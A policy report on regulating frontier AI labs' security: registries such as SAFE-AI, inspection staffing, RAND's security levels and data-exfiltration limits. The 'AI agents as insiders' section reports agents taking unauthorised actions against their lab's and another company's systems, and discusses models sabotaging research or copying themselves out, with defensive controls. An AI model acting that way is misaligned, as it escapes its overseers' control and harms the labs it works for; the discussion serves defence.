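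The ratings are therefore informed guesses about incentives. Government enforcement is rated "high" because a law could set a demanding standard and make labs follow it, not because a comparison of regimes found fewer thefts under that one. The ratings are also not entirely consistent, since a later comparison in the same study describes the burden of industry certification as moderate.

### How SAFE-AI would work

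SAFE-AI is the most detailed published plan that starts with a registry and ends with inspections. It would work as follows:

1. The lab registers. It assesses itself and reports its training runs through a secure portal, including the estimated computing power, the type of model and the source of the computing.
2. The regulator assigns the lab to a tier. In the illustrative version, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations puts its developer in Tier 1, and one trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ puts it in Tier 2. Anything smaller falls into Tier 3, where developers register and certify themselves.
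3. Labs in the top two tiers look for weaknesses in their systems, buildings, staffing practices and suppliers, and then write a security plan. Tier 2 labs must meet a fixed list of controls. Tier 1 labs must also achieve certain outcomes, such as preventing skilled state hackers from copying or altering the weights, by whatever means they choose.
4. The regulator reviews the plan and inspects the lab to see whether it follows the plan. Tier 2 labs get a yearly audit. Tier 1 labs get regular audits as well as penetration tests by government teams.
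5. The lab keeps reporting. It must disclose a significant security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and summarise lesser ones every quarter. Employees can report violations confidentially.

If a lab fails a security check, the regulator normally starts by giving it a list of corrections and deadlines. The regulator can then impose fines, and it can halt training or deployment for repeated or severe violations.

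SAFE-AI therefore falls between certifying and approving. Officials approve the security plan but use their power to stop a lab only when something has gone badly wrong. Mitch and colleagues leave open whether a lab may train a model while officials are still reading its plan. This matters because a lab that has to wait for an answer is in effect applying for a licence.

The regulator would be a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department, built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with the labs. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the tier thresholds and oversee major enforcement decisions.

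An act of Congress would be a firmer basis for a registry than the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but Congress can let a law lapse. The security rules for chemical plants, which SAFE-AI is partly modeled on, lost their legal authority in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

### The 2026 argument over approval

Some labs now want the government to have a veto over model releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from the same month, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but it also warns against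 giving regulators overly broad power.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside labs, and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

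Anthropic's June proposal is much milder about security than about dangerous models. Labs would publish a high-level description of their security programmes and regularly test their own defences. A designated agency would record what labs report and could ask for details. The evaluators in the November essay could do better, but only if their job included checking the lab's locks and access logs as well as its models.

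David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest companies, gets a regulator to serve its interests. Sacks had already objected to the labs' requests in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) describes how he challenged the idea that labs need government permission to slow down. Sacks thinks developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

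Some evidence supports the worry about capture. Mitch and colleagues report that many small businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for US defence work a serious barrier to entry. A large lab might welcome a rule requiring a $10 million security programme, which would cost 0.1% of its revenue if it earned $10 billion but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million.

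For a security registry, though, a threshold removes much of the problem. New York's form applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so no start-up has to fill it in. But a threshold can't prevent the large labs from shaping the standard to suit themselves, since they employ so many of the people who understand the subject. This is a bigger danger with an industry consortium than with a government office, because a consortium gives the labs a formal role in writing the rules.

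Critics who favour regulation have a related worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow down. Neither Karpf's suspicion nor Sacks's shows that a particular rule is bad, because a rule that benefits a lab can also protect the public. The best way to judge a rule is to look at who would have to comply and what it would cost them.

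Sacks proposes that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has also chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December. Liability might work well when a company's product injures a customer, but it fits stolen weights poorly because the victim of an attack would have to discover that the attacker used a stolen model, work out whose it was, and persuade a court to blame the lab for what a thief did. Liability also wouldn't give the government any information about a lab's security before the theft.

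*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, goes further towards approval. It would treat AI much as the United States treats nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The national standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the labs, much as the Pentagon stations its own staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens. Companies that hid known risks would face consequences.

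The scale would appeal to a registrar because it would measure both the danger of a model and the protection it needs. However, the agencies would have to publish it within six months, which is very little time given that the UK's institute was still describing the necessary practices in October as yet to be developed. In that time, the agencies could produce a decent list of basic controls for each level, but probably not an agreed way to defend against the most capable attackers.

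In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies similar gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop.

### When a security finding becomes political leverage

A government that can stop a lab for bad security can also threaten to stop it for other reasons. The closest test of this is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

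The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army that relies on a product has reason to worry if the supplier can change how it behaves, particularly when the two disagree about what the product is for. But this risk is separate from the risk that a thief could copy the weights, so a lab with excellent protection against theft could still fail a test for it.

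The courts have split over the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's reasoning. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Because the two cases involved different laws, both rulings can stand, and a lab in a similar dispute could not be confident that a court would protect it.

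Opponents of a registry with the power to approve models can fairly say that it would give officials another such weapon, which would reach beyond government contracts. If the law let a registrar withhold approval for "security" reasons without defining "security", the registrar might hold up the next model from a lab that had annoyed the government. But the Pentagon acted without a registry, and denying a registry the power to approve models would not take away the powers the government already has.

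Lawmakers can limit the danger by defining the registrar's powers narrowly. The law could restrict findings to theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, and exclude disputes about how customers may use a model. It would also require the registrar to give written reasons, meet a deadline and accept a quick appeal to a court. SAFE-AI's board offers some protection too, although members appointed by the president may not resist the president for long. Some of these limits make sense even for a registry with no veto, because its registrar could still harass a lab with constant inspections.

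On balance, there is a good case for starting with recording and a right to inspect, and for using any power to stop a lab only when it has had a chance to fix a serious fault and has not done so. Officials would learn most of what they want to know, and a lab in a dispute with the government would have less to fear. But a lab could keep working for some time after an inspector found that its security was poor.

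### Government staff or outside assessors

McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry, with as little outsourcing as possible. They concede that outside firms can often work faster and more cheaply, and that governments use them for complicated products. But US regulators relied on private agencies to rate the risk of bonds, and reliance on those ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis. The US aviation regulator let manufacturers certify parts of their own aircraft, and investigators found failings in Boeing's certification after a string of crashes and technical faults. A government that does the work itself also builds expertise it will need later.

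Conflicts of interest like these could be severe in the AI industry. If there are only five to ten frontier labs, an assessor that specialises in them has only five to ten possible customers. Losing one over a harsh report could cost it a large share of its income. The problem is smaller if the registrar chooses and pays the assessor and recovers the cost through a fee on all the labs.

Outside assessment can also fail because the tests are technically weak. Companies that handle payment cards must follow a security standard run by the card industry, and automated scanners check some of them for known flaws. Mitch and colleagues report that when researchers tested the scanners, some did not detect such flaws reliably, so companies with serious weaknesses could still get certificates.

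Still, many specialists see a place for assessors from outside government. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) aim for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading AI companies' security practices as well as their safety practices. A private firm can offer salaries an agency can't match, and hire a specialist in, say, data-centre hardware for three weeks without creating a permanent post. A critic of the labs might also trust a private firm more than an agency that answers to a hostile or friendly president.

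For now, government assessment may be faster than private assessment. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's federal blueprint from June, relies on private assessors, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in its review that someone would have to build that industry from scratch. It argued that a government-run assessment could be faster, with roughly five frontier labs to cover. The institute also examined the plan's main requirement, that CAISI evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

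The American electricity industry and the government share the work of regulating reliability, though this arrangement took forty years to develop. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a body called NERC to promote reliability standards. The standards were voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC asked for legal powers, and in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress passed a law that let NERC penalise companies that broke the standards. The industry still drafts the rules, but they become mandatory once the federal regulator approves them.

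NERC's history is good evidence that voluntary standards leave gaps even when every company depends on the others. AI labs depend on one another far less than power companies do, so a voluntary scheme would probably work less well for them. But a 2019 federal review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that even with legal backing, NERC's cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover recognised best practice. Government rules can also become outdated. The chemical regulator, for example, had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

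For a lab registry, it would be sensible for government staff to make the decisions and lead each inspection, and to hire outside specialists for technical jobs such as penetration tests. The agency would need enough in-house expertise to tell a good test from a poor one, because otherwise the contractor would in practice be making the decisions.

### How many inspectors a registry would need

Inspection powers are of little use without inspectors. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers more than a million care providers, insurers and related organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was at one point just 60, or one for roughly 17,000 organisations. Breaches and complaints rose sharply over the same period. The department in charge cannot routinely visit every organisation, so it relies on random audits, breach reports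 and complaints.

New York's AI office is starting even smaller, although it has far fewer companies to watch. On 21 September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office receives the labs' reports, and must also write an annual report on frontier model safety and recommend changes to the law. One person might be able to read the files of a handful of companies, but could not also inspect their data centres.

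It is easy to estimate how many inspectors a registry would need. Suppose it covers 8 labs with 3 important sites each, such as an office and two data centres. It visits every site twice a year, and each visit takes 5 inspectors 15 working days. The total is 8 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 15 = 3,600 person-days a year. If each inspector works 200 days a year, the registry needs 18 inspectors.

All of these numbers are assumptions, and the answer moves in proportion to each of them:

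| Change to the assumptions | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 18 |
| 5 labs instead of 8 | 2,250 | 12 |
| One visit a year instead of two | 1,800 | 9 |
| 6 sites per lab instead of 3 | 7,200 | 36 |
| One day of preparation and writing for each day on site | 7,200 | 36 |
| 20 labs with 6 sites each | 18,000 | 90 |

The estimate leaves out managers, lawyers, and the people who read security files and incident reports, so the whole office would be larger. It also depends on the threshold for joining the registry. SAFE-AI's middle tier starts at 10²³ operations and requires yearly audits. If 100 companies fell into that tier, and each audit took three people five days, the registry would need another seven or eight inspectors.

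Even so, 18 inspectors would cost only $7.2 million a year, or $900,000 per lab, if each cost $400,000, a generous assumption meant to reflect competition from the labs. By contrast, sending one inspector for one day a year to each of the million organisations under HIPAA would take 5,000 inspectors. Mitch and colleagues similarly argue that having a small number of frontier developers allows closer and more tailored oversight than is possible in regimes with thousands of members. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because the inspectors would need to understand both data-centre security and machine learning, and to prefer inspecting a lab to working for one.

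The estimate also assumes that the registrar can spread visits evenly through the year. It can't do that if labs need the registry's approval to release a model, because the labs decide when their models are ready. If five labs finished new models in the same month and each needed all three of its sites inspected before release, the registry would have to make 15 visits, which would take 1,125 person-days. Its 18 inspectors would need more than 60 working days to finish them, so the last lab in the queue would wait about three months.

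FedRAMP could not keep up with the number of cloud companies that wanted authorisation, and some federal agencies responded by using services it had not cleared. An AI registrar with a queue of labs would face similar pressure to hurry its inspections or grant exceptions. A legislature that wants a registry with approval power would need to pay for enough inspectors to handle the busiest month, while a registry that only inspects can manage with enough for an average month.

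## Setting the security standard

A registry's inspectors can't report that a lab's security is adequate until someone has decided what the lab must protect and from whom. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "adequate" protection without specifying which attackers the lab must protect against. The two-person rule for copying weights works well against one dishonest engineer but less well against an intelligence service that can bribe two, and it doesn't protect research ideas, which an engineer can pass on in conversation. An inspector who confirms that a lab follows the rule perfectly therefore still can't conclude that the lab is secure.

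### What a lab has to protect

Much of the current debate starts from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It concentrates on the weights because they hold the results of a lab's spending on computing power, data and research. A thief who has them needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, since they form a very large file that few employees need to read directly.

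A lab's other assets need different protection:

- Source code includes the programs that train a model and the software that controls access to it. It takes up far less space than the weights, and many engineers need it every day.
- Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so a lab may be unable to keep it secret. It still has to stop outsiders from planting examples that change how the model behaves.
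- Research findings are the techniques and know-how behind a lab's progress, much of which exists only in people's heads.
- Computers and buildings matter because someone who can touch a server can try to get around its software protections, or simply destroy it.

Research findings are probably the hardest of these to protect. A finding may exist in code, in a slide deck and in several researchers' memories at once, and some of the most valuable ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), another RAND study, reports that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief a working model immediately, a stolen finding helps only a thief with the computers and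 engineers to use it, but it can improve every model that thief builds afterwards.

RAND's 2024 study deals only with theft. A registry that also covers sabotage would need questions about whether someone could secretly alter the weights, code or data, or disable the computers. A lab could prevent all theft and still do badly on these questions.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A rival company might open ordinary customer accounts, ask a lab's model a million programming questions, and train its own model on the answers. The rival's model would have different weights but would imitate the original, at least on the kinds of questions the rival asked.

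Guards, locked server rooms and approval rules don't stop an attacker from using a model's answers to copy it, because the lab itself sends out the answers. RAND suggests watching for unusual numbers and patterns of questions. The lab would need to look for these across all its customers as well as in each account, because an attacker can spread the questions over many accounts. It can also limit how fast each account gets answers. At a higher level of security, it can make small random changes to the outputs to make them less useful for copying.

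All these measures risk annoying honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to ask a million programming questions. RAND considers its AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures because the field is young. A security file should therefore describe protection against distillation separately from protection against theft. A lab could be very good at one and poor at the other, and an inspector who had checked only the server room would not know how well the lab prevents distillation through customer accounts.

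### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by what they can bring to a single operation. Its 2026 study uses the same categories and figures.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access to the lab |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access to the lab |
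| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider's access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

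Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who uploaded confidential files to a personal account, belongs in category 3. Disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs have little in common, but RAND puts them both in this category because defending against either costs about the same.

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state that already has a secret way into widely used software can reuse it cheaply, so the cost of an attack is a weaker guide to the danger from states than to the danger from criminals. States can also try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the top nations can each run more than 100 category 4 operations a year. If a lab had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

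The staff numbers also date from before AI systems could do much of a hacker's work. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. One person with $10,000 may soon be able to do what used to take ten professionals. A registrar who adopts these categories should define each one by the attacker's skills and regularly update the staff and budget figures.

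### What each security level adds

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five categories of attacker. For example, a lab at SL3 can probably stop a criminal gang or an insider. SL5 is defined more weakly, as security that one could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority state operations.

RAND lists the minimum measures it would expect at each level. It based these on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

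| Level | Weights | Buildings and devices | Staff and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab encrypts weights where it can, limits access and logs who opens them | It relies on cloud providers' guarded data centres | Staff get basic training, and the security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and the lab looks for stray copies | Data centres log visitors; offices have cameras, alarms and guards | Outsiders test the system before the lab counts it as secure |
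| SL3 | A few central copies exist, and staff can use them only in ways that make copying difficult | Every route to the servers has two locked doors or guarded checkpoints; guards look for intruders about every hour and hidden devices about every month | The lab runs background checks and an insider-threat programme; elite outside teams attack its systems, and testers try to get into its buildings |
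| SL4 | Weights sit on isolated servers, with hardware limits on outgoing data and encryption even while the model runs | Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the servers, and no pair of people can reach them without further approval | The lab tests employees' integrity, vets investors and tries to steal its own weights |
| SL5 | Except for production use, weights sit on a network with no outside connection | Someone supervises every visitor, and the equipment has advanced protection against leaking signals | Executives and key staff get personal protection, and the lab searches for flaws nobody has yet discovered |

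SL3 makes the biggest difference to insiders. The lab gives researchers software that runs the model and returns only the results, instead of giving them the weights file. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Copying a whole model would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. A lab where any engineer can approve another's request would therefore fall short of SL3.

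RAND also expects two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. A second password doesn't count as a layer if the same stolen laptop would reveal both passwords.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND therefore says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab might do everything on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a gang, or it might leave out one item and still be safe because it does something equivalent. The lists give a registrar a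 sensible first set of questions, but the attacker definitions are more useful.

### From RAND's levels to a working standard

Two later projects fill in some of what RAND left out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider how to protect research findings from the same five attackers, drawing on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. Their main defence is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know everything. At the second level, people share findings on a need-to-know basis. By the fifth, the compartments are strictly separated, and a researcher in one of the most sensitive compartments can't work in another. These measures are in addition to those that protect the weights. A lab can choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its findings, so "SL4" in a registry entry means little unless the entry also names the asset.

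The other project is an attempt to turn SL5 into a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data-centre companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft standard and a roadmap as its main products. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

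In the draft, the most important models stay in "weight enclaves", groups of computers that each occupy a single building. Only software that the lab has tested and digitally signed can run there. The enclaves sit inside a larger private network with no connection to the internet, where researchers do most of their work. The buildings meet US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

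The draft has the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approve these rooms. That makes sense for a voluntary standard, but in a registry it would amount to self-attestation, even if the walls met the government's specifications.

### Matching the level to the model

RAND's scale describes how to stop each kind of attacker, but a government still has to decide which kinds a given lab must be able to stop. That depends on what a thief could do with the lab's model. Mitch and colleagues include proportionality among their guiding principles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies start by telling the government how they protect their weights and training runs, with rules that could follow RAND's levels and become stricter as models become more capable.

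A simple version might require only SL2, mainly to protect the company's own property, for a model that can do no more than one already free to download. It would require at least SL3 for a model that could substantially help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, because well-resourced terrorist groups are in category 3. A model that could give a state a decisive military or scientific advantage would need SL4 or SL5, because it will attract that state's best hackers. The case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for SL5 is a lab close to automating AI research completely.

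The levels in that example are debatable. A state might steal a model it has no use for and then leak it, so a lab guarding a model with biological abilities might have to worry about states too. The weights could also be stolen before anyone has finished testing what the model can do. A registrar could therefore set a provisional level based on the computing power a lab plans to use, and lower it if tests show that the model is less dangerous than expected. RAND also mentions protecting unassessed models by default.

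Anthropic has used a similar approach, with its own scale of "AI Safety Levels". Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 includes measures to protect model weights and prevent misuse. The company started preparing these protections before it had a model that needed them.

Anthropic has since changed its promises. The old policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a lab that held back alone might fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the February 2026 version keeps the ASL-3 measures and requires protection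 against insiders. For the whole industry, that version recommends RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a chapter of industry-wide recommendations.

Other labs have accepted at least a minimum standard by signing the security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The chapter covers threats from insiders and non-state outsiders, which are close to RAND's category 3. The signatories have therefore in effect promised something like SL3, though the Code doesn't require RAND's specific measures.

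It is much harder to say what level any of the labs has reached. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy gives model weight security about two pages out of more than a hundred. A summary of that length can mention some important controls, but it can't show that a lab would withstand a gang with a million dollars. RAND's two studies describe the levels without grading individual labs. They come closest when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues remark that most frontier developers might already be using the measures at the lower levels. Their caution is right, since experts' impressions are no substitute for testing the defences.

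### Fixed rules and required results

Once a registrar has chosen a security level, it can write the standard as prescriptive or outcome-based rules. Prescriptive rules require particular measures, such as two locked doors between the street and the servers. Under outcome-based rules, labs must achieve a result, such as preventing any single employee from taking the weights, but can decide how.

Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and much easier to inspect, because the inspector only has to check that the specified measures are in place. But a lab can satisfy them without being secure, and they go out of date. A rule from 2022 about what employees may do with the weights would probably not have covered AI agents. Outcome-based rules, which the US chemical security programme used, allow for new methods and for differences between labs. They demand more from the inspector, who has to judge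 whether an unfamiliar arrangement works, and they make it easier for a lab's lawyers to argue that it complies.

RAND warns that companies can follow a very flexible framework carefully and remain insecure, while a rigid one can draw a security team's attention away from the company's actual weaknesses. It leans towards a prescriptive framework because frontier labs are more alike than companies in general. A registry could reasonably use fixed rules for the basic measures that experts agree on, and required results for defence against states, where experts disagree. SAFE-AI divides its rules between its two upper tiers in much the same way.

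A general security standard isn't enough on its own. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and many technology companies are certified to it. A company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, assesses its risks and chooses controls to deal with them. An outside auditor then checks that it has done this properly. The certificate is good evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way. But the standard doesn't specify which attackers a company must defend against, so a lab that planned only for ordinary criminals could hold the same certificate as one that planned for the Chinese or Russian intelligence services. The certificate also might not cover the data centre that holds the model weights.

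RAND similarly criticises general frameworks for increasingly letting each organisation define its own needs, even where a security failure would harm many people outside it.

General standards are still useful as a starting point. Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that often leaves blanks for organisations to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets each organisation specify which ones. The SL5 draft emphasises operations involving the most important models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people to hold the lab's highest level of vetting. A registrar could fill in the same catalogue's blanks for lower security levels, which would probably be quicker than writing a new catalogue.

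Europe is also working on a more specific standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which was still a draft in May. However, it covers AI systems, which the EU's AI Act regulates separately from the general-purpose models covered by Article 55.

### A limit on outgoing data

The best outcomes for a registry are ones that an inspector can measure. One good candidate is a limit on how much data can leave over a connection each day, because model weights are large files and a low limit makes them slow to steal. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can send the whole file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, so a thief could finish before anyone looked at an alert. If hardware on the connection lets out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, the same file takes 1,000 days.

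The limit has to be in hardware, because a thief who controls the lab's software could switch off a software limit. It also has to apply to the total across all connections. RAND gives the example of allowing perhaps 50 approved researchers 1 gigabyte a month each. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte file, but someone who had broken into all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months.

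Even 1,000 days is too optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. Developers can store each weight less precisely, using 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or so, and the model will still work fairly well. That alone would cut the time to 250 days. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a thief might get dangerous abilities from a fraction of them. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, or 100 gigabytes in this example.

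RAND's example limits are also much stricter than 1 gigabyte a day, which would let out 36.5% of the file's size in a year. RAND suggests less than 1% a year for one kind of researcher access at SL3, and about 5% a year for all connections at SL4.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take the full 1 terabyte | Time to take a 100-gigabyte version |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit connection | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
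| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| 5% of the file a year (137 megabytes a day) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (27 megabytes a day) | 100 years | 10 years |

The right limit depends on how long the model will be worth stealing. Two years may be long enough if newer models overtake it by then, but a model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better ones appear.

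RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether limits like these are practical. They may well be for a lab's internal research, but a popular public service is much more difficult. If an average answer takes 2 kilobytes, 1 gigabyte a day is enough for 500,000 answers, far too few for hundreds of millions of users. The lab could divide the work among many isolated servers with a limit on each, but a thief who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the weights from each one. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their version depends on the weights being much larger than the output the lab needs to send. They suggest reducing that output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

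A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop a thief from walking out with a disk. The SL5 draft requires labs to use encrypted disks for any transfer above the limit, so they would have to guard those disks and their keys very carefully. The limit doesn't protect a forgotten backup server outside the protected network either. Small secrets can get out without exceeding it, since a lab's most important code might fit into a single day's allowance and a research finding into a single email. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, which uses answers that the lab meant to send, or sabotage, which depends more on what enters the network than on what leaves it.

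### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now write code and run experiments on labs' own networks, with access that an outside hacker would want. The OpenAI incidents of July 2026 showed that such agents can take unauthorised actions against their lab's systems and even another company's.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider. Their draft has no measures specifically for this yet, though many defences against spies would also help. The limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same way whoever sends it. Under the draft, models would also run their research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't authorized to see it.

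Some measures against insiders, such as background checks and the threat of prosecution, don't work on AI agents. The two-person rule can also fail if engineers let agents act through their accounts, because one agent could request a copy of the weights and another could approve it. The standard should require two humans to decide whether to copy the weights, each with a security key that no agent can use. A security file should also list the agents that can reach sensitive systems, just as it lists employees, and name someone who can shut down each agent.

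### Whether SL5 is out of reach

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies. Two years later, the SL5 Task Force is still aiming for 2028 or 2029. Its draft leaves basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without access to government information, and whether long-distance links between data centres can ever be safe from the best state hackers. If the links can't be made safe, labs may have to give up training one model across several sites. AI chips also lack some of the necessary protections, and manufacturers need years to add them.

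Strict security could also severely harm a lab's work. The top level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for protecting research findings includes on-site living quarters, a ban on remote work and restrictions on travel. Many researchers would leave to work elsewhere.

These are good reasons not to demand SL5 from every lab now, but they don't count against SL2 or SL3, which use mostly familiar measures. Because the work for SL5 is slow, there is reason to start early. A lab can't put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in the month after it discovers that a model is dangerous. The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and Nevo proposes a national sprint to develop what is missing. A registrar could ask labs that expect to need SL5 for dated milestones, such as a suitable site, a contract with a chip supplier and a certain number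 of vetted staff. An inspector can check these long before the whole system exists.

A lab might still train a model that needs SL5 before anyone can provide it. The government would then have to choose between delaying the model and accepting the risk, a decision outside the scope of a security standard. But if the registry records the level the model needs separately from the level the lab has reached, officials can at least see the gap. A registrar who called SL4 "adequate" because nothing better was available would hide the danger from them.

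## Who must register, when, and what they must file

A standard describes how well a lab should protect a model. To apply it, a registrar has to know which labs and models exist and where the weights are. That knowledge depends on what the law requires labs to register, when, and in how much detail.

### Models, companies and sites

A law can require registration of models, companies or sites. New York registers companies, the EU lists models, and the US chemical security programme registered sites. A security registry needs to cover each model, the company that trained it and every building that holds it.

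The registry needs separate entries for companies, models and buildings. Owners and background checks belong in the company's entry, the required security level in the model's, and locks and guards in the building's. One data centre may hold a dozen models, so if the registry had only model entries, the lab would have to describe the same locks twelve times and would eventually miss a description when updating them. If it had only company entries, an official couldn't tell which building to inspect for the most dangerous model.

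The simplest solution is to link three sets of records, covering companies, sites and models. The company record gives the lab's legal name, owners, emergency contact and vetting rules. Each site record describes a building and names whoever controls it. Each model record gives the security level the model needs and links to every site that holds a copy, so a lab that moves the model's weights only has to change a link.

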